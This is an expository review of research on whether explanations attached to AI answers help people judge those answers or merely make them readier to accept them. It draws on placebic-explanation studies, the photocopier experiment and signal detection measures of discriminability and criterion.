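# Explanations as trust cues for people and as information for model students

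## How people and models are used to test explanations

AI systems usually give reasons with their answers. A chatbot adds supporting facts, a reasoning model shows its working, and some image or text classifiers highlight the pixels or words that most influenced the decision. All of these count as explanations, whether or not they reflect how the system reached its answer. Explanations are meant to help readers check an answer, but they can also just make it easier to accept. Researchers need experiments to tell these two effects apart, and in many of these experiments a model now replaces the human reader.

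In a 2024 study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if a woman put one grain on the first square and doubled the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size and so got the wrong number. One participant, who used chatbots every day, judged the answer correct and changed their mind only after checking sources. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the study's tasks, and in 9 of those the participant ended up agreeing with it.

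A researcher could also test the same reasoning on a model, using a common method. The model studies a set of questions with ChatGPT's answers and reasons, and the researcher counts how often it then predicts ChatGPT's answers to new questions. Reasoning that starts from the wrong board size helps this model predict what ChatGPT will get wrong next time, so the explanation may well earn a good score. Nobody has run this test on the rice question, but the result follows from the scoring method, which counts the model's correct predictions and not the people who come away with a wrong number.

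### Why decisions and not ratings

People can prefer an explanation that helps them less, so asking whether they like it is an easy but unreliable test. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed participants photographs of meals and asked them to decide, with advice from a simulated AI, whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One type of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and another showed four plates that the AI classed as similar. People preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they were better at catching the AI's errors with the example plates.

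People can be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. After each practice case, a third of them got useful explanations, a third got placebic ones (text in the form of a reason that carries no relevant information), and a third got none. The two groups with explanations reported equal satisfaction. On ten later cases without help, the people who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than the placebic group, which did no better than the people who had no explanations. In Kim and colleagues' later experiment with 308 people, participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and their ratings were almost the same for explained answers that were right (5.52 on average)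 and wrong (5.51).

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical decision theory to define the value of an explanation. A person sees a case and an explanation and chooses an action, and the explanation's value is the expected value of that action, given the truth. If a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the probability that the person decides correctly. Explanations from leading models did poorly by this standard. When people judged whether short texts came from a human or an AI with the models' explanations beside them, they were right 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The models themselves were good at the task, so reasoning that works for a model does not necessarily help a person.

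### Why models replace people

Researchers who run decision experiments have to pay participants. Kim and colleagues paid 320 people $3.75 each, $1,200 in all, and got 2,464 usable judgments on twelve questions. Running such a study once is affordable, but Wang and Hu (2026) point out in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* that repeating it for every new interface or model version means finding new participants each time.

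People also get through far fewer examples than machine learners, which can train on thousands. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compares its machine learners with the human ones in an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. Each person in that study trained on only 16 or 32 examples, and many of the differences between explanation methods were statistically insignificant.

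Speed matters most when researchers want to improve explanations through training as well as test them. Shu and colleagues spent four months collecting 21,263 decisions from volunteers, then fitted a small neural network to those decisions and used its predictions as the reward for a model that writes explanations. During training, that model drafts eight explanations for each text, and every draft needs a score immediately, which volunteers could not supply. In a new experiment, people reading the trained model's explanations reached an estimated 63.7% accuracy. So a model can be a useful substitute for people, at least when it is fitted to a lot of human data.

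The remaining advantage of testing with models is repeatability. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe human evaluation as hard to reproduce, whereas anyone can rerun a model whose weights are public and fixed. Reruns may not match exactly, though, since Wang and Hu found that the layout of the computation changed a model's probabilities for identical prompts. Kenny and colleagues recommend models as a complement to user testing. In their view, models only need to rank explanations in the same order as people would, even if the raw scores differ.

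Pruthi and colleagues also object to using human subjects because people's preconceived notions may impair their ability to predict a model. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure how much information an explanation carries, but a study of how explanations affect people needs to measure the role of those preconceptions too.

### Trained students, model readers and simulated users

A "model student" is any model that stands in for a human recipient of explanations. The term covers three quite different procedures.

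A *trained student* learns from explanations and then works without them. In Pruthi and colleagues' version, a "teacher" model labels film reviews as positive or negative and marks the words behind each label. One student trains on the reviews and labels alone, while another also gets the marked words. Both then label new reviews, and the explanations are scored by how much they improve the student's agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is correct. Explanations are withheld at test time because they could otherwise reveal the teacher's label, for example by marking the first word for "negative" and the second for "positive". The method also gives no credit for generic reasons. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of an admissions committee that explains a decision by saying it received far too many applications, which doesn't help future applicants understand how it chooses.

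A *model reader* reads an answer and its explanation and judges the answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. The model returns one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", which the researchers group into reject or accept. Because the image, question and answer stay the same, any change in the verdicts comes from the explanation or from chance.

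A *simulated user* is a model that takes the role of a human participant. Wang and Hu ran an existing human experiment, Rel-A.I., on models. The model reads an agent's stated specialty, a question and only the opening of the agent's answer, which sounds more or less certain. It must choose between relying on the agent and looking the answer up. Wang and Hu compare its choices with the published reliance rates for 50 people. The goal is to match what people did, whether or not they chose wisely. The experiment varies the expressed certainty and the subject rather than the reasons given, but the same procedure could test reasons. Shu and colleagues' network is similar, but it learned from recorded human decisions, while a simulated user works from instructions.

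Some models used to test explanations may have a social response to them, meaning that they are swayed by the mere fact that someone offered a reason. A trained student cannot respond this way, because it never has an answer to accept or reject. For a model reader the question is empirical, and such a response seems likely, since most of the models that Cai and colleagues tested accepted more wrong answers when a plausible explanation was attached. A simulated user might correctly predict that people will defer to a reason without being swayed itself, or it might be swayed in ways that people are not, so both its predictions and its own response need to be checked.

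Results from one procedure do not always hold for another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares scores from a trained student with scores from a model judge. The two agreed best for reasoning that a model writes out in words. For feature highlights turned into template sentences, the correlation was weaker or negative. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that the student–teacher method is not designed to follow the protocol of a human study, and that its developers' human and algorithmic results differed significantly.

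### Reliance, and how to count it

*Reliance* means adopting the AI's answer as one's own. *Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong answer, *under-reliance* means rejecting a right one, and *appropriate reliance* means avoiding both errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance somewhat more broadly, to include delegating a task one should have done oneself, but experiments with right and wrong AI answers measure only the narrower kind.

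All of these are behaviours. Ibrahim and colleagues describe trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to act well. The two often go together, but someone short of time may use an answer they only half believe. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace a count of people's decisions.

The simplest way to measure reliance from people's decisions is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. But this also counts people who already held that answer and didn't rely on the AI. Kim and colleagues' experiment is vulnerable to this problem because they chose yes-or-no and either-or questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so participants' own guesses often matched the AI's wrong answers. One remedy is to ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, then count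 how often they switch. For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the AI's figure.

Whichever way acceptance is defined, two rates are needed:

- *acceptance of right answers*, the share of the AI's correct answers that the reader accepts;
- *acceptance of wrong answers*, the share of its incorrect answers that the reader accepts, which is the rate of over-reliance.

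A perfect reader accepts 100% of the correct answers and 0% of the wrong ones. Someone who accepts every answer also gets 100% on the correct ones, so that rate alone is not enough to show whether a reader can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### Telling better judgment from readier acceptance

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, turns these two rates into two more informative numbers. It assumes that each answer leaves the reader with some impression of how plausible it is, and that the reader accepts whenever the impression passes a threshold. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the impressions overlap, so mistakes happen in both directions. Discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression of right answers and that of wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to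 the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which in terms of acceptance become:

d′ = z(acceptance of right) − z(acceptance of wrong)

c = −½ [z(acceptance of right) + z(acceptance of wrong)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is roughly 1, and z(16%) is roughly −1. A higher d′ means the reader tells right answers from wrong ones better. A lower c means the reader accepts all answers more readily, and a negative c means the reader leans towards accepting.

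Without explanations, a hypothetical reader accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Since z(70%) = 0.524 and z(40%) = −0.253, d′ is 0.524 + 0.253 = 0.78 and c is −½ (0.524 − 0.253) = −0.14. The table adds two explanations this reader might see.

| Condition | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
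| Fluent explanation | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Checkable explanation | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Both explanations make readers accept more right answers, and the fluent one has the larger effect. But the fluent explanation also makes readers accept wrong answers 50% more often, and d′ does not change. It is a *trust cue*, a feature that makes readers more willing to accept an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The checkable explanation raises d′ and barely changes c.

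Overall accuracy would obscure this difference. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the fluent explanation raises the share of answers that the reader judges correctly from 68% to 76%, but only because accepting more answers helps when the AI is usually right. If the AI is right half the time, the same explanation lowers the share from 65% to 62.5%. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply the same two measures to people taking AI advice. They find that, in general, accepting advice more readily improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt it when the person is more accurate. Cai and colleagues observed this masking in practice when their judges' average accuracy fell by less than two points while their rejection of wrong answers fell by more than twelve.

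The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out. If that assumption is badly off, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in d′. We also can't tell from c why acceptance went up, because an explanation that makes every answer seem a little more plausible has the same effect on c as one that makes the reader less demanding.

Even so, researchers can use the two numbers to test whether any given explanation raises d′, lowers c, or does both, for any reader that accepts or rejects answers.

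## Why people accept an answer because a reason is attached

A placebic explanation contains nothing that could help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, so it can't raise d′. If people who see one still accept more answers than people who see none, the presence of a reason alone has lowered c. Decades before AI researchers looked for this effect, psychologists looked for it in an experiment at a photocopier.

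### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied how often people respond to a request without attending to its meaning. In a library at the City University of New York, an experimenter approached people who had put their papers on the copier and, just before they paid, asked to go first to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The experimenter gave no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

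"Because I have to make copies" adds nothing, since that is what a copier is for. People who attend to the content should therefore treat it like a request with no reason. People who follow a habit of granting favours that come with reasons should treat it like the real reason. The experiment had 120 participants, and this is how many let the experimenter go first:

| Wording | Small favour | Large favour |
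| --- | --- | --- |
| No reason | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty reason | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real reason | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect, while the real one still seemed to help, though that difference was not statistically significant. Langer and colleagues concluded that people start to think about a reason once saying yes takes some effort. Later cost-benefit accounts of when people check an AI's explanation follow a similar logic.

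Popular retellings tend to leave out the large favours. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) discusses a business book that credits the word "because" itself with the persuasion. He points out that compliance, pooled across small and large favours, was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. On those figures, the empty reason raised compliance half as much as the real one.

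The data are also very noisy. The famous jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. Gelman gives it a standard error of 14 percentage points, so it is a little over two standard errors from zero. The evidence that the empty reason helps more with small favours than with large ones is even weaker, with an estimated difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19. The design had weaknesses too. The experimenter knew the hypothesis in half the sessions. The size of the favour also depended partly on how many pages the other person was carrying, so people who faced small and large favours may have differed in other ways.

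Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, retested the copier study by Langer and colleagues (1978) and got a different result. In her first study, 82 people complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so people must have paid attention to the content. In two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons within the asker's control got less compliance than the requests Langer and colleagues had used, and neither study reproduced the 1978 result. This was only a partial replication, because some of the wordings were new. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is surely true but doesn't help much in predicting when an empty reason will work.

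Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, reproduced the original pattern of compliance. They also found signs of attention in situations meant to produce mindlessness, and they argued that compliance is the wrong way to measure mindlessness. That seems right. Someone can notice that the reason is silly and still let a stranger copy five pages, because it only takes a minute. So the pattern could be real even if mindlessness doesn't explain it.

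### What a bare reason might do

Langer and colleagues explain their results by habit. In their account, people follow a familiar "script", such as "favour, plus reason, so comply", without processing new information. They also tested the idea by posting a pointless questionnaire to people in Manhattan. Physicians returned it 55% of the time when the cover letter took a form the researchers thought was familiar, and 32% of the time when it didn't. Among people picked at random from the phone book, the supposedly familiar form got fewer replies (20%, against 37%), and the researchers decided afterwards that they had guessed the familiar form correctly only for people like themselves. If habit also governs how people treat AI answers, any text shaped like a reason should raise acceptance, as long as its form is familiar and accepting takes little effort.

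A related idea is that people go by surface cues when they can't or won't weigh the content. The best-known version is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. In this model, people with enough motivation and ability judge a message by its arguments, and everyone else relies on cues such as its length, its fluency or the writer's standing. Habit would require only a recognisable reason, but if surface cues are responsible, a long and fluent explanation should persuade more people than a short and clumsy one with the same content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which the fluency and framing of language models' explanations kept people trusting wrong answers.

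Readers who are least able to judge the content should be the easiest to sway. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) provides some support for this. With text explanations, people who had no experience of AI trusted its suggestion in 76.7% of cases when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. These explanations had real content, though, so the result can't isolate the effect of surface features.

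Treating a reason as a sign of competence can also be sensible. Suppose a reader thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right, and knows that people give reasons for 80% of their right answers but only 40% of their wrong ones. Because right answers are twice as likely to come with a reason, seeing one doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 75%. The reader can conclude this without looking at what the reason says. But if a chatbot attaches a reason to every answer, the presence of a reason should leave the reader at 60%. A reader who still goes up to 75% every time will accept more answers (a lower c) without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones (the same d′).

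In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) suggest something similar: an agent may gain credibility just by being willing to discuss a topic. If people make this kind of inference, the effect should fade as they learn that a particular system always gives reasons. An obviously empty reason might even reduce trust, because someone who tries and fails to explain an answer probably doesn't know it. By the same arithmetic, the reader's estimate in the example falls to about 33% if no reason is given. An experiment that finds more trust with an empty reason than with none may therefore be measuring the trust lost by giving no reason.

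People may also accept an answer because they feel they understand it. Shymanski and colleagues, in their Social Security paper, describe a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people overrated their understanding of an AI system after reading explanations too limited to convey how it worked. They lowered their ratings after taking a test on the system. If this feeling makes people accept answers, having them use the explanation before they decide should weaken the effect.

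Courtesy may also matter, since it is ruder to refuse someone who has given an excuse. That makes the photocopier result hard to apply to AI. The people at the copier were doing a stranger a favour and didn't have to believe anything, and people owe an algorithm little or no such politeness. Shymanski and colleagues describe two experiments that compared human and machine sources. Liu (2021) found that placebic explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. Lee and colleagues (2022) found that such explanations made human comment moderators seem less biased but made no difference for AI moderators. Courtesy could produce this difference, as could an inference about competence that people draw only about other people, but a habit triggered by wording alone would not.

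Courtesy and the feeling of understanding would not sway a reader without manners or feelings. But any reader that has learned that reasons and right answers go together, including a language model trained on human writing, could infer from an attached reason that the writer is competent. Habit and surface cues are harder to classify. People learn habitual responses over years of social life, and fluent text may persuade partly because it is pleasant to read. However, a system without feelings could also learn to associate "because" with agreement, or length with quality.

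### Empty and bad explanations from AI systems

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the photocopier study's design to a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, all with an IT background, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. A third saw no explanations, a third saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and a third saw real ones that described the calculation and gave the system's certainty.

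Afterwards, 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of 10 in the placebic group and all 10 in the real group. In the group without explanations, 2 people felt they had understood how the system processed the data, compared with 6 in the real group and 8 in the placebic group, even though the placebic explanations contained no information about the processing.

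The researchers also looked at whether people chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch, which was the option the mother liked least. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people did in each of the other groups. With groups this small, a gap of that size would occur by chance about 9% of the time. A bigger problem is that the placebic text wasn't quite empty. It included the claim that users would get the best result with the recommendation because the algorithm had calculated it, and the four people who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to a promise about the outcome rather than to the mere form of a reason.

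*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, reports a school experiment in which 37 students aged 13 to 18 solved maths exercises on Wiski, a website that suggested what to do next. One group saw a placebo explanation, which said that the website recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The placebo did not raise any of their trust ratings above those of students who saw no explanation, and the placebo group gave the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. Some students complained that the text explained nothing, while one wrote that they trusted the algorithm because the site said it had made the recommendation.

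Yet the students who saw the placebo accepted more of the recommendations than those who saw nothing (p = 0.039). This is probably the best direct evidence that an empty explanation can change what people do with an AI's advice, but it isn't strong. The test was one-sided, so it looked for a difference in only one direction, which halves the p-value. The reported statistics also imply that the comparison covered only 20 students. Picking the next exercise from a list is a low-stakes decision, so a student might follow the suggestion without believing that it was the best one.

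In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen recruited online workers to solve chess puzzles that involved forks and pins, two common attacking tactics. After a wrong move in a practice puzzle, everyone saw the right one. One group also read a placebic explanation ("This move is the most advantageous"), and another read an "actionable" one, with information they could use later ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Everyone then solved test puzzles without help. People scored higher on each puzzle if they used fewer moves and less time.

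The researchers had expected any explanation to leave people more satisfied than none, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. Shymanski and colleagues made the same prediction for the Social Security experiment, but people given placebic explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people given none. So placebic explanations can be as satisfying as useful ones without being more satisfying than no explanation.

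In the chess experiment, the placebic group scored significantly higher during practice than the group without explanations. In the test, the placebic group's average score fell by 21%, while the actionable group's rose by 2%, and the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that empty explanations gave people confidence in the agent, and then in themselves, without teaching them anything. That is possible, but we can't tell from the practice scores whether people relied on the agent more, because the scores mix speed with accuracy and the recommended moves were always right. The test comparison also leaves out many attempts that people didn't finish or seemed to solve by brute force, so the groups being compared were no longer fully random.

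Bad explanations can also make people trust a system less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students a simulated system that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. Some students saw highlights on the animal's face or other telling features, some saw highlights on the background or a vague patch of fur, and some saw none. Regardless of the highlights, the system was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the rest. After 40 pictures, the students predicted whether the system would get each of 50 new ones right and then estimated its accuracy.

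Students who had seen the meaningless highlights expected more errors than they had observed. The sensible highlights didn't raise estimates of the system's accuracy above those of students who had seen no highlights. If the presence of an explanation were enough, the meaningless highlights should have helped, or at least done no harm. A defender of the presence effect could reply that a box around some grass lets people see that the system is using the wrong part of the image, while "because the algorithm calculated it" gives them nothing to object to. Shymanski and colleagues make this distinction too. The cat and dog experiment shows that people react to content when it is easy to judge. It doesn't show whether they would have relied on the system, since anyone can tell a cat from a dog without help.

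Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, used explanations that sounded good but were unrelated to how the answer was produced. They asked 80 people whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. After judging ten songs from the lyrics and a short clip, participants saw the predictions of a supposed AI that was right only half the time. For half of the participants, each prediction came with a "bogus explanation", which the researchers made by picking a random line of the lyrics and asking ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had mattered most.

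Bogus explanations had no detectable effect on reliance in a task where hardly anyone relied on the AI. Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none, but that gap is well within chance. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched about 8% of the time in both groups. The group with explanations had also taken longer over its first answers and got more of them right before it saw any explanation, and three of its members recognised several songs. Asking people to commit to an answer first may have made them stick with it.

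### Reported trust and actual decisions

The Eurovision participants who saw bogus explanations reported more trust in the AI than those who saw none, but the two groups' decisions hardly differed. Their median trust scores were −0.22 and −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, although only 31 of the 80 people filled in the questionnaire. Among the maths students, explanations made no difference to the ratings, but students who saw them accepted more recommendations. In both studies, a researcher with only the questionnaires would have drawn the wrong conclusion about behaviour.

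In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people who gave the system higher trust ratings tended to follow its advice more (r = 0.425), but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it. Oddly, the correlations the paper reports for the separate explanation conditions are negative.

Most experiments on explanations don't include a placebic group, which limits what they can show about the effect of an explanation's mere presence. When Buçinca and colleagues compared AI advice on meals with and without explanations, explanations raised average trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and the share of correct decisions from 68% to 74%. The higher accuracy suggests that the content was useful. The higher trust could have come from the content or from the presence of an explanation, and the two can't be distinguished without a placebic group.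 Eiband and colleagues recommend placebic text as a standard baseline for this reason. Ooge and colleagues agree, but advise against using it in real products because it may make a system seem less honest.

A placebic group can't reveal much if people accept nearly every answer or almost none. In the Eurovision task, almost nobody switched. At the other extreme, *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) notes that people often trust algorithmic recommendations that come with no explanation. When they do, adding a reason can't increase acceptance much.

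The other result on behaviour comes from *The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Freel and colleagues, 2024). According to Shymanski and colleagues, that study found that placebic explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. People's decisions changed, but we can't tell from agreement alone how much of the change was over-reliance.

An empty reason may therefore sometimes make people more willing to follow an AI, but the evidence is thin. Only the experiment with Eurovision songs measured how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They did so 7% of the time with bogus explanations and 9% without. The experiments with the nutrition app, the maths exercises, chess, Social Security, and the cat and dog pictures did not measure this.

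Sample size is a large part of the problem. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong answers without an explanation and 50% with an empty one, a difference that would matter a great deal in practice. If each person judged one answer, an experiment would need about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With ten people per group, as in the nutrition experiment, the difference would have to be about 50 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected. Experiments in which each person judges many answers can use fewer people, but they would still need answers of both kinds and explanations that really are empty.

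## How explanations change acceptance of right and wrong AI answers

Most explanations from AI systems contain some information, so they could improve people's judgment as well as make them readier to accept an answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined which of these happens. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only with AIs that outperformed both the people and the best human–AI team. People could therefore have improved just by following the AI more often.

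Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the people it was helping. Participants worked on tasks from three datasets, and in some conditions the AI's recommendations came with explanations. People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. Other researchers have since looked for the same pattern with language models, and two of their studies report enough figures to calculate d′ and c.

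### General-knowledge questions

Kim and colleagues had 308 participants each answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but participants weren't told this and got no feedback. To produce the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They edited both explanations into the same format, an answer followed by supporting details, so participants couldn't spot a mistake from the layout.

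When answers came without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Even with no explanation, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the questions were ones that most people get wrong on their own, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

Explanations also made people more confident. On a seven-point scale, average confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. People were also less likely to ask a follow-up question. With a bare answer, they wrote one 71% of the time when Theta was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%. In real use, this drop could matter as much as the change in acceptance, because a follow-up question is one of the few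 ways to discover an error.

When Theta gave no explanation, adding links to sources raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because the people who clicked were more careful. Adding an explanation to an answer with sources undid most of the benefit, raising acceptance of wrong answers to 76.9%.

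Three of the twelve explanations written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% with a consistent one, compared with about 73% with no explanation. The average over all twelve therefore understates how persuasive a consistent explanation for a wrong answer is. However, the three questions with contradictory explanations may have been unusual in other ways, which could account for some of the difference.

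### Exam problems that readers can't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who couldn't work out the answers themselves, since people who can don't need the explanations. They recruited high-school graduates who had studied maths, physics and chemistry but mostly couldn't solve problems in those subjects from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant judged eight AI answers to these problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a $3 fee.

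The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- one group saw the answer alone;
- one saw the answer and the full reasoning trace;
- one saw the answer and a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots show;
- one saw the answer and a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct;
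- one saw the answer and a two-sided explanation, with arguments both for and against it.

People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones, so they could barely tell them apart. One-sided explanations raised these rates to 74.0% and 58.0%. The rates were 75.0% and 54.0% with reasoning traces, and 67.7% and 46.9% with two-sided explanations.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't really support this. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong answers, which suggests they were informative. They also write that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only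 group, but the summary group did too, accepting 66.0% of right answers and rejecting 51.0% of wrong ones.

Every kind of explanation also lowered "false trust", which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% with the answer alone, 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure in the answer-only group to its members' limited knowledge, which is plausible, but that figure is still the baseline for judging explanations.

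### Better judgment and readier acceptance together

Neither study reports d′ or c. The last two columns below come from applying the usual formulas to each study's pooled acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **General-knowledge questions** | | | | |
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
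| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |
| **Exam problems** | | | | |
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

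The negative d′ values for general knowledge reflect the trick questions, so the changes between rows matter more than the values themselves. Adding an explanation to a bare answer lowered c by 0.25 for the general-knowledge questions, and adding a one-sided explanation lowered it by 0.24 for the exam problems. These drops are nearly the same, even though the two experiments used different people, tasks and models. Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources also lowered c by 0.24.

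But d′ also rose, by 0.17 for general knowledge and by 0.28 for the exam problems with one-sided explanations. On these numbers, explanations both informed people and made them more willing to accept answers. The exception is the general-knowledge condition with sources, where d′ was slightly lower with an explanation than without one.

Reasoning traces lowered c without raising acceptance of wrong answers. This is possible because better judgment should, by itself, make readers reject more wrong answers. If the trace group had kept its d′ of 0.57 but been as cautious as the answer-only group, it would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost exactly the rates of the two-sided group. So traces and two-sided explanations seem to have helped people's judgment about equally, but people who read traces were also more willing to accept answers. Because half of the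 AI's answers were wrong, the two groups ended up with the same accuracy, 60.4%.

If every judgment counts as independent, the fall in c for general knowledge without sources is about three standard errors from zero, while the rise in d′ is only about one. For sources, the rise in d′ is about three standard errors from zero and c hardly changes. The exam study is much smaller, with about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group. Its rises in d′ are between 0.9 and 1.6 standard errors from zero, and the fall in c with one-sided explanations is a little under two. Judgments by the same person aren't independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger. Pooling also hides differences between people and between questions, which usually makes d′ look smaller than it is for a typical reader.

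The better-established effect is therefore that explanations lower the criterion, making people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. The evidence on whether explanations also raise d′, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is weak both ways. The description "persuasive but not informative" is correct only if they don't.

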